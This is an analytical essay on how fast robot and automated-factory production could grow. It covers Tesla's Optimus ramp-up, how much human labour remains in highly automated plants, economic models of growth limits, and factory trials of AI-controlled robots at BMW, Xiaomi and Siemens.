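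Tesla has not published its current output of Optimus robots. Its update for the third quarter of 2026 calls production an "Early Ramp" but gives neither the line's capacity nor its production rate, as EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) points out. The available figures are unofficial. According to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, production had risen roughly tenfold in recent months. Lambert, summarising the same report, gives a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

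Tesla's output rose tenfold in a few months, but if "several hundred" means 500, August's output was still only 2.5 percent of the planned 20,000 a week. Reaching that rate in one year would mean doubling output about every ten weeks. Output grew faster than that over the summer, when Tesla was moving from small test batches to regular production. Later doublings will be harder because each one will need thousands more sets of parts every week.

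The hands are the hardest part of Tesla's Optimus robot to make. The fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects and tough enough to survive constant use, and Musk points out that they can't heal as human skin does. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that custom gears are also causing reliability problems. *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how Tesla is developing a glove with touch sensors that workers could replace quickly, instead of building the sensors into the hand.

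Optimus's suppliers are struggling as well. In *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, 易 (2026) reports for the Chinese technology site Huxiu that the robot has about 10,000 parts and that its output depends on the weakest link in the supply chain. A new car can use wheels and mirrors from established suppliers, but Musk has told investors that everything in the robot is new and that no supply chain for it existed. Some suppliers can't maintain quality at higher volumes, and the Fremont line has had trouble with misaligned parts. RAND's equation can't quantify the effect of these problems, but its data would lead us to expect a slow start for a new product with new parts on a new line.

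Reducers could be another obstacle. If each Optimus needed as many reducers as the robot that Denain and Rivière describe, making a million robots a year would require twice the world's current output of the scarcest types. Tesla makes many of its own components, so it may be able to avoid the shortage, but it would then have to ramp up production of those components too.

Tesla has missed its earlier targets for Optimus by a wide margin. The table combines targets reported by Tangermann, Lambert and Owens with the results so far.

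| Date of target | Target | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,000 to 2,000 or so robots working in Tesla's factories by 2025 | Musk said in January 2026 that none was doing useful work |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025 | Missed |
| Reported in September 2026 | More than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 | Several hundred a week in August |
| October 2026 | First deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
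| October 2026 | About 20,000 a week, after at least a year | Not yet due |

After Tesla missed its 2025 targets for Optimus, Musk declined to give a target for 2026, according to Electrek. His most recent forecast is for large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026).

These misses are only partly evidence about how fast factories can ramp up. They are also evidence about the date of full automation, because in 2025 Tesla was still trying to make a robot that worked. The design problems continue, and Tesla does not intend to sell the version it is now producing. The version it sells will have to pass stricter durability tests, and Musk wants to be sure that robots won't wear out after a month of use. Robots that lasted only a month would also invalidate the growth calculations, because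 the economy would have to replace its whole robot workforce twelve times a year before it could expand.

The ramp-up and the robot's abilities also depend on each other. Tesla lacks the data to train Optimus, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks. At 500 a week, that would take 20 to 40 weeks to build. Slow production therefore delays the training needed to make the robots useful enough for other companies to want them.

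### Who builds the robots?

Other companies are increasing production too, mostly of simpler machines. The Chinese company Unitree has about 40 percent of the world market for four-legged robots, according to Denain and Rivière, which would be roughly 32,000 robots in 2025. Chinese manufacturers, led by Unitree, have brought prices more than 90 percent below those of Boston Dynamics, an American rival, and a basic model now costs about $1,600.

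Humanoid sales are also growing quickly. The consulting firm Frost & Sullivan counted 36,000 humanoids sold worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, more than twice Denain and Rivière's estimate for all of 2025, although the two counts may use different definitions. Frost & Sullivan's count includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed models, and only 6,000 were full-size humanoids with the kind of AI that the forecasts require.

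Humanoids seem to do almost none of the work of building other humanoids. Tesla uses most of its Optimus robots for testing, training and data collection. The ones that work in its factories stay in supervised areas and are programmed for specific tasks, according to Lambert. Tesla moved workers and engineers from the Model S and X to the robot programme, and dozens more from the Model Y. Managers want a continuous automated line, but The Information reports that automated equipment is one source of trouble, as it was for the Model 3. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, which would make 20 robots a year per employee if it reached its target.

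At this stage, relying on people need not slow robot production. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Most of these workers would not need advanced skills and could train while the factories were being built. A large country could supply even 120,000 workers, although that figure leaves out the people who would make the parts.

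## How much human work remains in highly automated plants, and how far does it limit growth?

People can staff the first robot factories, but if every new plant needs some workers, an economy that keeps doubling will eventually run out of people to staff them. How soon this happens depends mainly on how much human work each plant still needs.

### Inside the unattended hall

The most useful staffing figures come from Philips's electric shaver plant in Drachten, the Netherlands. *Skilled work, without the worker* (Markoff, 2012) describes 128 camera-guided robot arms assembling shavers there three shifts a day, 365 days a year. Several dozen people worked each shift, about a tenth as many as at Philips's plant in Zhuhai, China, where workers assembled shavers by hand.

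The Drachten site as a whole employed far more people. Industrial Automation India's *A Future-Proof Assembly Concept for High-End Razors*, a case study of the plant's assembly equipment, gives a figure of 1,500, and Evertiq's *Philips shed 100 workers in Holland* gives the same number before a planned cut of 8 percent. Running a line around the clock all year takes four or five crews, so if "several dozen" means 50 people per crew, the robots needed 200 to 250 people, or about a sixth of the site's workforce. Some of the others worked in Philips's research and development centre at Drachten.

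"A tenth as many" also exaggerates how much labour the robots saved, because Zhuhai made more shavers. According to the same case study, Zhuhai produced 20 million a year and Drachten close to eight million. If Zhuhai had ten times as many workers and made 2.5 times as many shavers, each shaver took four times as much labour there. Drachten's robots therefore left about a quarter of the assembly work to people. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different years and Drachten's shavers had three heads while Zhuhai's had two.

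BLDGBLOG's *The Robot A-Z* (2010) quotes a press report that "you might see four people" on a FANUC factory floor the size of a football field. But FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* mentions unmanned operation only for machining, where it can last for long hours, including nights and weekends. Robots also do a lot of the assembly, and in the factory for servo amplifiers (the electronics that drive motors) they do everything from mounting circuit boards to testing. In the factories that make machine tools and moulding machines, however, people still work beside collaborative robots to assemble heavy parts and spindles, the rotating shafts that hold cutting tools. FANUC has more than 8,000 employees, although many design, sell or service machines.

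Yamafuji and Kawamura (2008), in *Factory Tour to INA Facility, Nidec Sankyo*, counted about 180 employees at a smaller Japanese robot plant, of whom 80 worked in design, 50 in manufacturing, and 50 in support jobs such as purchasing and quality control. If robots had taken over all the manufacturing, 130 people would still have worked there. But the growth forecasts assume that AI can do design and purchasing, so most of those 130 jobs would not limit growth. The jobs that matter here are the physical ones, which occupied a bit over a quarter of the staff.

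Reports on China's new "dark factories" need similar care. New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* describes Xiaomi's phone plant in Changping, Beijing, as 100 percent automated. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* puts the figure at 81 percent and says people still do supervision and maintenance. Both could be right, because New Atlas also refers to "key manufacturing processes", which may exclude the tasks people do. Neither percentage measures the hours of human work per phone.

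In *探访“黑灯工厂*, 武 and 洪 (2026) found hardly anyone in a Shenyang machine-tool maker's hall at ten at night, while driverless carts and robot arms fed more than ten large milling machines. A manager told them that workers used to load the machines by hand and tend one or two each, and that the automated line had raised production efficiency by 50 percent. If this means output per worker, each part still takes two thirds as much labour as before, even though the hall looks empty. 武 and 洪 also describe an ore-processing plant with no operators inside, which staff still run from a control centre two kilometres away.

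### How far a few leftover tasks can stretch

If all the workers freed by automation can move into the remaining work, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/*s*, where *s* is the share of labour hours that machines can't take over. The quarter of assembly work left at Drachten would allow a fourfold increase, or two doublings.

The exact share of work left to humans, *s*, has only a modest effect on how long fast growth lasts. Halving *s* adds only one doubling, so if we expected 5 percent of the work to remain and it turned out to be 10 percent, fast growth would end about one doubling earlier.

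This is why Binder argues that leaving one task in 20 to people "changes the growth dynamics less than you might think". Binder also argues that only the work needed for physical production limits industrial growth, because an economy can build factories quickly whether or not AI can replace doctors, lawyers and babysitters. This loosens the limit, since people from the rest of the economy could move into production. If production employed a fifth of all workers and machines could do 95 percent of its work, moving everyone else into production could in principle raise output 100-fold.

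But not everybody will move. Some people will keep jobs that customers want a human to do, and others will retire, live in the wrong place or be unable to learn the work. If a fraction *m* of the freed workers move, output can grow by a factor of 1 + *m*(1 − *s*)/*s*. The table shows how quickly the limit falls as *m* falls.

| Share of freed workers who move | Limit if 5 percent of the work is left | Limit if 20 percent is left |
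|---|---|---|
| All | 20-fold (4.3 doublings) | 5-fold (2.3 doublings) |
| Half | 10.5-fold (3.4 doublings) | 3-fold (1.6 doublings) |
| A quarter | 5.8-fold (2.5 doublings) | 2-fold (1 doubling) |
| A tenth | 2.9-fold (1.5 doublings) | 1.4-fold (0.5 doublings) |

If half the displaced workers move into the jobs that still need people, the economy loses at most about one doubling, which barely weakens Binder's case. If only a tenth move, an economy where people still do 5 percent of the work gets one and a half doublings, and most of the industrial explosion doesn't happen.

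### Can the freed workers do what is left?

There are some reasons to expect many people to move into factory work. Binder thinks factories might employ more people at first, because high prices for machinery would make hiring profitable. Xiaomi began retraining assembly workers as robotics technicians in 2024, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *The Tech Enabling China's 'Dark Factories'*. AI could also make retraining much quicker. If AI directed workers in the way Forethought describes, a former office worker might be able to fix a machine without understanding it.

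The premise is weakest if the leftover tasks need scarce skills. Suppose 4 percent of working hours go to packing and 1 percent to commissioning new equipment, and machines can do everything else. Plenty of people could learn to pack. But if commissioning work grew in line with output, and the number of people able to do it could only triple, output could only triple too, however many packers were available. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) includes this sort of limit in a growth model by giving each skill its own fixed supply of workers.

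Commissioning could also become a larger share of the work, since a fast-growing economy installs far more equipment. In Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries, machinery has about 15 times its present share of output. Suppose commissioning machinery takes 0.5 percent of working hours now and is the only job that machines can't do. The simple formula then gives a 200-fold limit. But if commissioning rose in line with machinery's share of output, it would take 7.5 percent of hours for the same total output, and the limit would be about 13-fold.

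So an estimate of *s* from today's economy is probably too low if the remaining human work is in building and equipping factories, and too high if it is in shops and hospitals. The staffing figures for Drachten and Ina don't show which is the case, because they cover plants that were already running.

### Will the leftover tasks shrink in time?

Binder's other premise is that companies will have automated the last tasks by the time output has grown 20-fold. That would give them a little over ten years, longer than a yearly doubling suggests. With a half-year construction lag and half of output reinvested, Binder's first two doublings take 6.6 years. At the same reinvestment rate, each later doubling takes about 20 months.

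If people still had to do some of the work after that, growth would slow but might not stop. Once every available worker is doing leftover tasks, output can grow only if each product takes fewer human hours. If those hours fell by 10 percent a year, output would grow by about 11 percent a year and double in six and a half years. To keep doubling output every year, companies would have to halve the hours every year or eliminate them.

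Factories have recently automated some of the tasks that earlier automation left to people. At a TCL television factory in Huizhou, China, a robot with 3D vision now plugs connectors into the ports on each set, which people used to do by hand. *Inside China's factories, computing power is reshaping manufacturing* (Zhang 2026) reports that 99.8 percent of products have passed inspection since TCL introduced the robot. FANUC has automated some of the preparation for unattended machining, such as supplying cutting fluid and changing the jaws that grip the workpiece on a lathe. *Xiaomi показала завод будущего, который учится и становится умнее* (Jin 2026) reports that a software system at Xiaomi's Changping plant has cut the time needed to fix a fault from two hours to three minutes. If technicians used to spend those two hours on the repair, one technician could now look after many more machines.

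Engineers can also change a product to eliminate a difficult task. *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline*, a LessWrong post by someone who has worked as a manufacturing engineer, prompted a discussion of this. The engineer concedes that wiring harnesses still need people, but notes that electric car makers replace many flexible cables with stamped metal conductors, which machines can stack and bolt. Refrigerator makers avoid handling foam sheets by producing the foam inside the refrigerator wall.

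However, some kinds of human work have hardly shrunk for decades. The automated share of Volkswagen's assembly work was no higher in 2012 than after the company redesigned its lines in 1997. The last 5 percent would consist of tasks that companies had already failed to automate, so it could be harder to automate than the work before it. But companies would also have more reason to try. Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* shows that automating some steps of a complex job raises demand for human work in the remaining steps, while automating all of them lowers it. If one human step limited a whole factory's output, automating it would be worth a great deal of money.

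### Weak links

Some economists think bottlenecks will slow growth for much longer than Binder expects. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest ones limit total output. Machines have improved at least five percentage points a year faster than people, so an economy gains by handing more tasks to them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, there would have been essentially no productivity growth up to 2023, even though existing machines would have kept improving.

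They then run the model forward. Growth speeds up slowly for at least 75 years and reaches 5 percent a year or more in every scenario. Output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060. They call these results very preliminary, mainly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks each industry had automated.

It would be easy to conclude that weak links impose a tighter limit than 1/*s*, but the reverse is true. The limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far more of one task can make up for less of another. The 1/*s* rule assumes that σ is zero, so that every product needs every task in fixed proportions. Jones and Tonetti assume only that σ is below one. If all tasks are alike, workers can move freely and machines do unlimited amounts of the automated tasks, output can grow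 by a factor of

(1/*s*)^(1/(1 − σ))

If people still do 5 percent of tasks, output per worker can rise at most 20-fold when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is zero, 42-fold when it is 0.2 and 400-fold when it is 0.5. The zero case is probably closest to the truth inside a factory, since extra steel can't make up for a machine that nobody has commissioned.

The slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model must therefore come mostly from how gradually machines take over tasks and improve at them. They simulate one future in which machines eventually do every task, another in which people keep a small set of tasks forever, and a third in between. Output per person looks "remarkably similar" in all three for the next 75 years. Whether machines ever take over the last few tasks hardly matters on that timescale, because so many others are still to be automated.

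In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder calls the usual forecast of slow growth "implicitly a prediction that full automation will not happen". Jones and Tonetti's first scenario is a counterexample, because full automation does happen there, but too gradually to make much difference for decades. They base the pace of automation on its history, while Binder starts from AI that can already do all human work. Their model is therefore an argument that full automation will come later, and has little bearing on how fast an economy would grow afterwards.

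Assuming faster automation gives a very different result, even if people always keep some tasks. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* takes Davidson's 2023 growth model, in which larger AI training runs automate more tasks, and caps the share of tasks AI can ever do. With no cap, world output growth in the model peaks at 85 percent a year. With a cap of 95 percent, growth peaks at 71 percent a year and stays above 10 percent from 2037 to 2084. With a cap of 80 percent, growth still peaks at 44 percent a year, a rate that doubles output in under two years, but it stays above 10 percent only from 2038 to 2052.

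In that model, leaving a fifth of tasks to people roughly halves peak growth and cuts the length of the boom by much more. The effect is milder if the last tasks are hard but not impossible to automate. When the hardest tenth of tasks need up to a million times more training computation than the rest, full automation comes nine years after growth passes 10 percent, instead of five.

Bara makes the strongest claim about physical work. Bara starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AI with enough computing power eventually does everything essential to growth. Bara adds Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as grasping an object, can take far more computation than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics. If some essential physical tasks stay impossible for machines, workers keep a constant share of national income however much computing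 power there is.

That result is about wages, and output can still grow. In Bara's equation, growth is a weighted average of the growth in computing power and the growth in what human workers can do. If the two have equal weight, and computing power doubles every year while human work stays fixed, output still doubles every two years, because the equation lets more and more thinking make up for a fixed amount of manual work. Better planning might double a factory's output per worker, but it can't keep doubling it if somebody still has to pick up each part.

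Bara also gives a numerical example in which AI automates mental work in about 12 years and physical work in 92, but it starts with 10²² operations a year, which is actually an estimate of what the world's AI computers can do in a second. Correcting this shortens the time for physical work to about six years. The example also assumes only 500,000 workers in the whole economy, and a realistic number would lengthen the time again, so neither 92 nor six years is a very useful estimate.

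### Could a few industries grow on their own?

*The economy is a graph, not a pipeline* rejects the 1/*s* limit for a different reason. The formula assumes every part of the economy has to grow together, but a tenfold increase in mining doesn't require ten times as many lawsuits or medical appointments. In the industrial revolution, manufacturing grew far faster than farming. A group of automated mines and factories that made nearly everything it needed could likewise expand while the rest of the economy stayed the same size.

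Such a group would still have to buy a few things, such as computer chips, from outside, and how far it could grow would depend heavily on how much it bought. Suppose these purchases are worth 1 percent of its output, and the outside economy can spare a tenth of its own output to supply them. The group could then grow to ten times the size of the outside economy before it ran short. If the purchases were worth 10 percent of its output, it would run short when the two were the same size.

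One commenter objects that industries are too closely connected for any group of them to be self-contained. Almost everything depends, within a few steps, on steel, concrete, copper wire and many other basic goods. A self-contained group would need to make all of these at competitive prices, so it would be at least as large as the economy of a big country. The engineer replies that such a group could be much smaller than today's manufacturing sector, most of which makes consumer goods, but accepts that the 1/*s* limit would hold "initially", until the automated industries could supply one another.

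The objection is weaker against Binder, whose calculation already covers the whole American economy. A country-sized group is large, but several exist.

The more serious problem is human work inside the group. Leaving out hospitals and law courts removes their bottlenecks, but any group of industries that builds its own equipment has to include factories that make machine tools. If people have to do 5 percent of the work in those factories, the group will need more people as it grows. It can recruit them from the whole economy, but that only postpones the shortage. FANUC still needs people to help assemble its machine tools, and the jobs that GM, Tesla and Boeing handed back to people were also mostly assembly work, which a robot factory would need too.

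## Can AI perception and manipulation do the work that defeated earlier robots?

The assembly robots that GM, Tesla and Boeing gave up on mostly moved through stored positions, whatever was in front of them. Researchers have since trained neural networks that choose a robot's movements from camera images, and manufacturers have begun trying them on factory jobs. These networks handle variation much better than the old programs, but in most factory trials so far they have failed too often to work without people nearby.

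### How a robot learns a job

An engineer programs a conventional robot arm by moving its tip to each position the job requires and saving the coordinates. The arm then repeats the same positions on every cycle. If a part arrives two centimetres to the left, the gripper misses it. A camera can correct for this, as it does for the arms at Philips's shaver plant, but an engineer still has to decide in advance what the software should look for and how the arm should respond.

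A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works from less than four years of research. Developers usually start with a model that has learned from images and text on the web, so it can already match a word like "cup" to an object in a picture. They then train it on records of robots at work.

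*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence that controls two arms. It receives images from three cameras, the positions of the joints and grippers, and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". It first writes out the next step in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup". Another part of the network then produces a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, with 50 sets of joint angles for each second. The robot carries out the movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the process repeats. If somebody has moved the cup, the next chunk can adjust to its new position.

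Chunks let a large model supply commands fast enough to control a robot. Kadam and Parsa explain that the model can run only a few times a second, while the robot needs new commands tens of times a second to move smoothly.

Most of the training data comes from people who operate robots remotely while a computer records the images and movements. The network learns to predict what the operator did next. For π\*0.6, the developers used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots and tasks, then added demonstrations of each particular job. A robot trained only by imitation makes small errors that add up until it is in a situation that no demonstration covered, and it can at best match the people it copies.

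Amin and colleagues also had the robot practise. It attempts the job many times, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns from these records to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. An action gets a positive label if it brings the robot closer to success than expected, and a negative label otherwise. The first network, which controls the robot, trains on the actions and their labels. When the robot is working, the software always gives this network the positive label, so it produces the kind of movement that went well in practice.

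Practice more than doubled the number of espressos and mixed laundry items the robot completed per hour, and roughly halved its failures. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. To double its output of cardboard boxes, it needed two rounds of practice, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 in which an operator could step in. The method reduces human work, but people still had to judge the attempts, correct mistakes and put everything back for the next try.

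Newer models need less practice for each job. The training data for *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) are labelled for speed, quality and mistakes, and a separate model generates pictures of what the scene should look like a moment later. With no extra training for the job, π0.7 matched specialised models at running an espresso machine. It also folded a T-shirt on a type of robot that had never done laundry in training, about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with that robot. Kadam and Parsa report that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 also transfers skills between two different two-armed robots and a humanoid. Both are developers' demonstrations, and they show that one model can do many jobs, but they don't show that it can do any of them thousands of times without a mistake.

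### Which old faults does this fix?

The table lists the faults that troubled earlier automated plants.

| Old fault | What learned control improves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced parts | The robot adjusts its movements to what the cameras show | Parts the cameras can't see, and scenes unlike those in training |
| Flexible parts | The robot can learn to handle cloth, bags and cardboard without an exact model of how they bend | Unfamiliar materials and tight fits |
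| Force and touch | A robot with touch sensors can learn to correct its grip | Most models receive little or no touch data |
| Exceptions | The robot can retry, and can learn common recoveries | Rare faults, and faults in other machines |
| Product change | New demonstrations replace much of the reprogramming | Collecting the demonstrations, changing tools and testing the result |
| Wear of the machine | The robot can correct for small shifts in position | Complex hands and wrists, which add parts that can fail |

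A trial at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, is useful because the engineers published their failures. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how they adapted π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, to a single packing job. Two robot arms had to pick a transparent bag (holding a manual and a cable) from a pile, tuck it into a cardboard package beside the product, and push down anything that stuck out so the package would close flat.

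A robot following a stored list of positions could not do this, because the bags lie differently every time. But the engineers still had to arrange the workspace carefully, fixing the bin and the package in place and adding lights, and they traced a large share of the failures to cameras with a poor view. Kadam and Parsa also cite evidence that some vision-language-action models (VLAs) with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to a scene.

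Robots can now handle some flexible materials, but success with one may not carry over to another. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that Aitu, a Chinese company, has robots that separate pieces of fabric for sewing with a 97 percent success rate for one product category and one type of fabric. That result doesn't show whether robots can thread a wiring harness through a car body, where the harness is both flexible and hard to reach.

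Whether a robot can handle an exception depends on what has gone wrong. Zhu and colleagues recorded 242 demonstrations of recovering from mistakes such as failed grasps and picking up two bags at once. But in 65 percent of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents ended up on top of the product. Once, the hook on the cable's connector caught on the manual. The robot also couldn't learn to shake the bag so that its contents settled, partly because the model had no memory of what it had just done. π0.7 has a short visual memory, so this weakness may be temporary. A robot at a packing station still couldn't fix the broken die that ruined the unattended night shift described in *Working Without Workers*, unless it could move to the die and replace it.

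Product changes should become quicker. The Siemens engineers spent about two weeks at the plant and collected ten hours of demonstrations there, after about 900 practice demonstrations in a laboratory. That would have been a fast changeover if the result had been good enough. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) also says that the computing and data pipelines needed to adapt a model are difficult, which is why the company now sells this as a service. Some newer models can learn a task from a few demonstrations without full retraining, according to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026). The factory would still have to check that the robot did the new job reliably, which could take longer than teaching it.

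### Trials in real factories

Most of the results below come from the companies that make or use the robots. "Production" means that the robots worked whole shifts on products or orders for customers, while the factory trials were shorter or more limited tests.

| Robot and job | Setting | Work done | Time per cycle | Success and human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, loading sheet metal at BMW | Production | 1,250 hours, over 90,000 parts | 84 seconds required | Targets of over 99% and no interventions |
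| π0.6, packing warehouse orders for Ultra | Production | One full shift | — | 96.4% "autonomy" |
| Xiaomi humanoids, loading nuts, March 2026 | Factory trial | 3 hours | 76 seconds | 90.2% |
| Xiaomi humanoid, loading nuts, July 2026 | Factory trial | — | — | 98% |
| G2, tasks at an electronics manufacturer | Factory trial | 2,283 tasks in 8 hours | 13 seconds on average | No errors |
| Aitu, separating fabric | Factory trial | — | — | 97% |
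| π0.5, packing bags at Siemens | Factory trial | Two weeks on site | 60 seconds allowed | Perhaps 50–60%; people removed each bag afterwards |
| π\*0.6, assembling boxes | Developer's test | — | 600 seconds allowed | About 90% for folding and for labelling |

The BMW deployment in Spartanburg, South Carolina, involved the most production work. The humanoids took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture for conventional robots to weld. The humanoids had to place the parts to within 5 millimetres in about two seconds. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes ten-hour shifts every working day, and Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that there were two humanoids.

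Figure gives its targets for accuracy and interventions but not what the robots achieved. Its totals allow a rough check on speed. Each cycle loaded three parts, so 90,000 parts would be 30,000 cycles in 1,250 hours, or one every 150 seconds. BMW required 84 seconds per cycle. The robots may have spent the rest of the time waiting for the line, so the totals don't show whether they met that requirement.

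BMW then gave the next model, Figure 03, a different job. It takes parts from large containers and sorts them into a trolley in the order the assembly workers will need them (Torka, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*). In August 2026 a BMW executive said the humanoids were "still slower than humans" (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026). Mercedes is testing humanoids for sorting and handling components, and Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, intends to use its robots to organise parts for human assembly workers. All these car makers have chosen to start with jobs that supply assembly workers or welding robots, and people still do the assembling.

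Xiaomi's trial is closer to assembly. In March 2026 its humanoids spent three hours loading self-tapping nuts at its car plant and loaded both sides correctly in 90.2 percent of cycles, according to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026). At one cycle every 76 seconds, that would be about 14 failed cycles. Xiaomi's president told CNBC that keeping pace with the line was the biggest challenge, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test*.

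TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that four months later the success rate had reached 98 percent, one percentage point below that of human workers. This is fast progress on a real factory job, but Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out that Xiaomi did not say how fast the robot was working this time, how many parts it handled or how much help it had. Two newer jobs, sorting flexible side panels and folding parts bins, had success rates of 90 percent.

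The best success rates come from a Chinese robot called the G2. Besides its error-free shift, it tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker, according to Xinhua. *Roboty humanoidalne zmieniają przemysł* (Wojciechowska, 2026) reports that G2 robots succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time during a six-day livestream from a factory. (Xinhua names the maker as PIABOT Robotics and Wojciechowska as AGIBOT, but the robot appears to be the same.) These results suggest that AI-controlled robots can already be fast and dependable at narrow, repetitive jobs, although companies are more likely to publicise good results than bad ones.

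Zhu and colleagues write only that success at Siemens "did not meet expectations", but their breakdown of the failures allows a rough estimate of the rate. Their percentages fit 13 failed attempts in each of the two hardest trials. Each trial started with 30 bags, so the robot probably succeeded a little over half the time in those trials.

The warehouse robots show how a company can use such a model before it is fully reliable. π0.6 packed real customer orders for a full shift at "96.4% autonomy", according to Physical Intelligence. If that figure is a share of working time, people would have helped for about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift.

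Homes are much less orderly than factories. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure's humanoids completed 56 percent of household jobs, such as making beds, in 30 homes they had never been in. Factories can avoid much of this difficulty because they can keep the parts, lighting and layout the same.

### How often can a station fail?

A success rate of 99 percent sounds high until you count the cycles. At one cycle a minute, a station completes 480 cycles in an eight-hour shift, so 99 percent success means about five failures. The table also shows how much human time this takes if a worker needs five minutes to put each failure right. (It ignores the cycles lost during the stoppages.)

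| Success per cycle | Failures per shift | Human time per shift | Share of one worker's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 4 hours | 50% |
| 98% | 9.6 | 48 minutes | 10% |
| 99% | 4.8 | 24 minutes | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.48, or one in two shifts | 2.4 minutes | 0.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.048, or one in about 20 shifts | 14 seconds | 0.05% |

A robot with 99 percent success therefore leaves about a twentieth of the station's work to people, the same share as in Binder's one-task-in-20 example. At 98 percent, it leaves about a tenth. On an unbuffered line of 50 such stations, robots with 99 percent success would still stop the line 240 times a shift.

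But not every failure has to stop the line. Human workers at Xiaomi's nut station succeed only about 99 percent of the time, but a worker who drops a nut picks it up and tries again, so the plant doesn't call a technician. If a robot with 99 percent success could correct nine in ten of its own failures, it would need help once in two shifts, as often as a robot that succeeded 99.9 percent of the time but couldn't recover from failures. If it could correct 99 in 100, it would need help once in about 20 shifts. At 30 seconds each, the corrections would take less than two and a half minutes a shift.

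Figure's targets at BMW only make sense if the robot can recover in this way. A ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot could misplace parts four times and still meet the target of over 99 percent. To meet the target of no interventions as well, it would have to correct those mistakes itself.

A robot has to detect a mistake before it can correct it. If it missed one failure in ten, it would pass on a faulty product about once every two shifts, even if it fixed all the rest. The type of failure matters too. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* compares two hypothetical models, one that succeeds 94 percent of the time but takes 12 unsafe actions, and another that succeeds 91 percent of the time and takes two. A factory might sensibly choose the second.

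Very high reliability also takes a long time to prove. The G2's perfect eight hours can't rule out a failure rate of about one in 760, because a robot that failed that often, or three times in an average shift, would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through one shift without a failure. To be 95 percent confident that a robot succeeded 99.99 percent of the time, a factory would need to see about 30,000 cycles without a failure, which would take more than 60 shifts at one cycle a minute.

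Xiaomi's failure rate fell from 9.8 to 2 percent in four months, halving about every seven or eight weeks. At that pace, it would reach 0.01 percent in roughly another 13 months. I wouldn't be surprised if it took much longer, because engineers usually fix the common failures first, and the rare ones take more cycles to find. But progress could be faster if a better general model arrived in the meantime.

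### Is there enough robot data?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is among those who think a shortage of data will hold robots back. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable collection of data on robot movements existed, so companies have to produce one.

Training humanoid robots by demonstration is slow. Reuters visited a training centre in Liuzhou, China, where people wearing headsets guide humanoids through jobs such as sorting crates. A novice trainer might get one usable movement in 300 attempts, and an experienced one might get one in 50, according to *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). Staff said the centre had no clear path to profitability.

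Even so, the datasets are growing quickly. Physical Intelligence trained its first model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, while *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000. Xinhua reports that another new Chinese centre, in Cixi, has 40 robots and expects to produce more than 90 hours of effective training a day. At that rate it would match π0's dataset in under four months and reach a million hours in about 30 years. Thirty such centres could reach a million hours in about a year.

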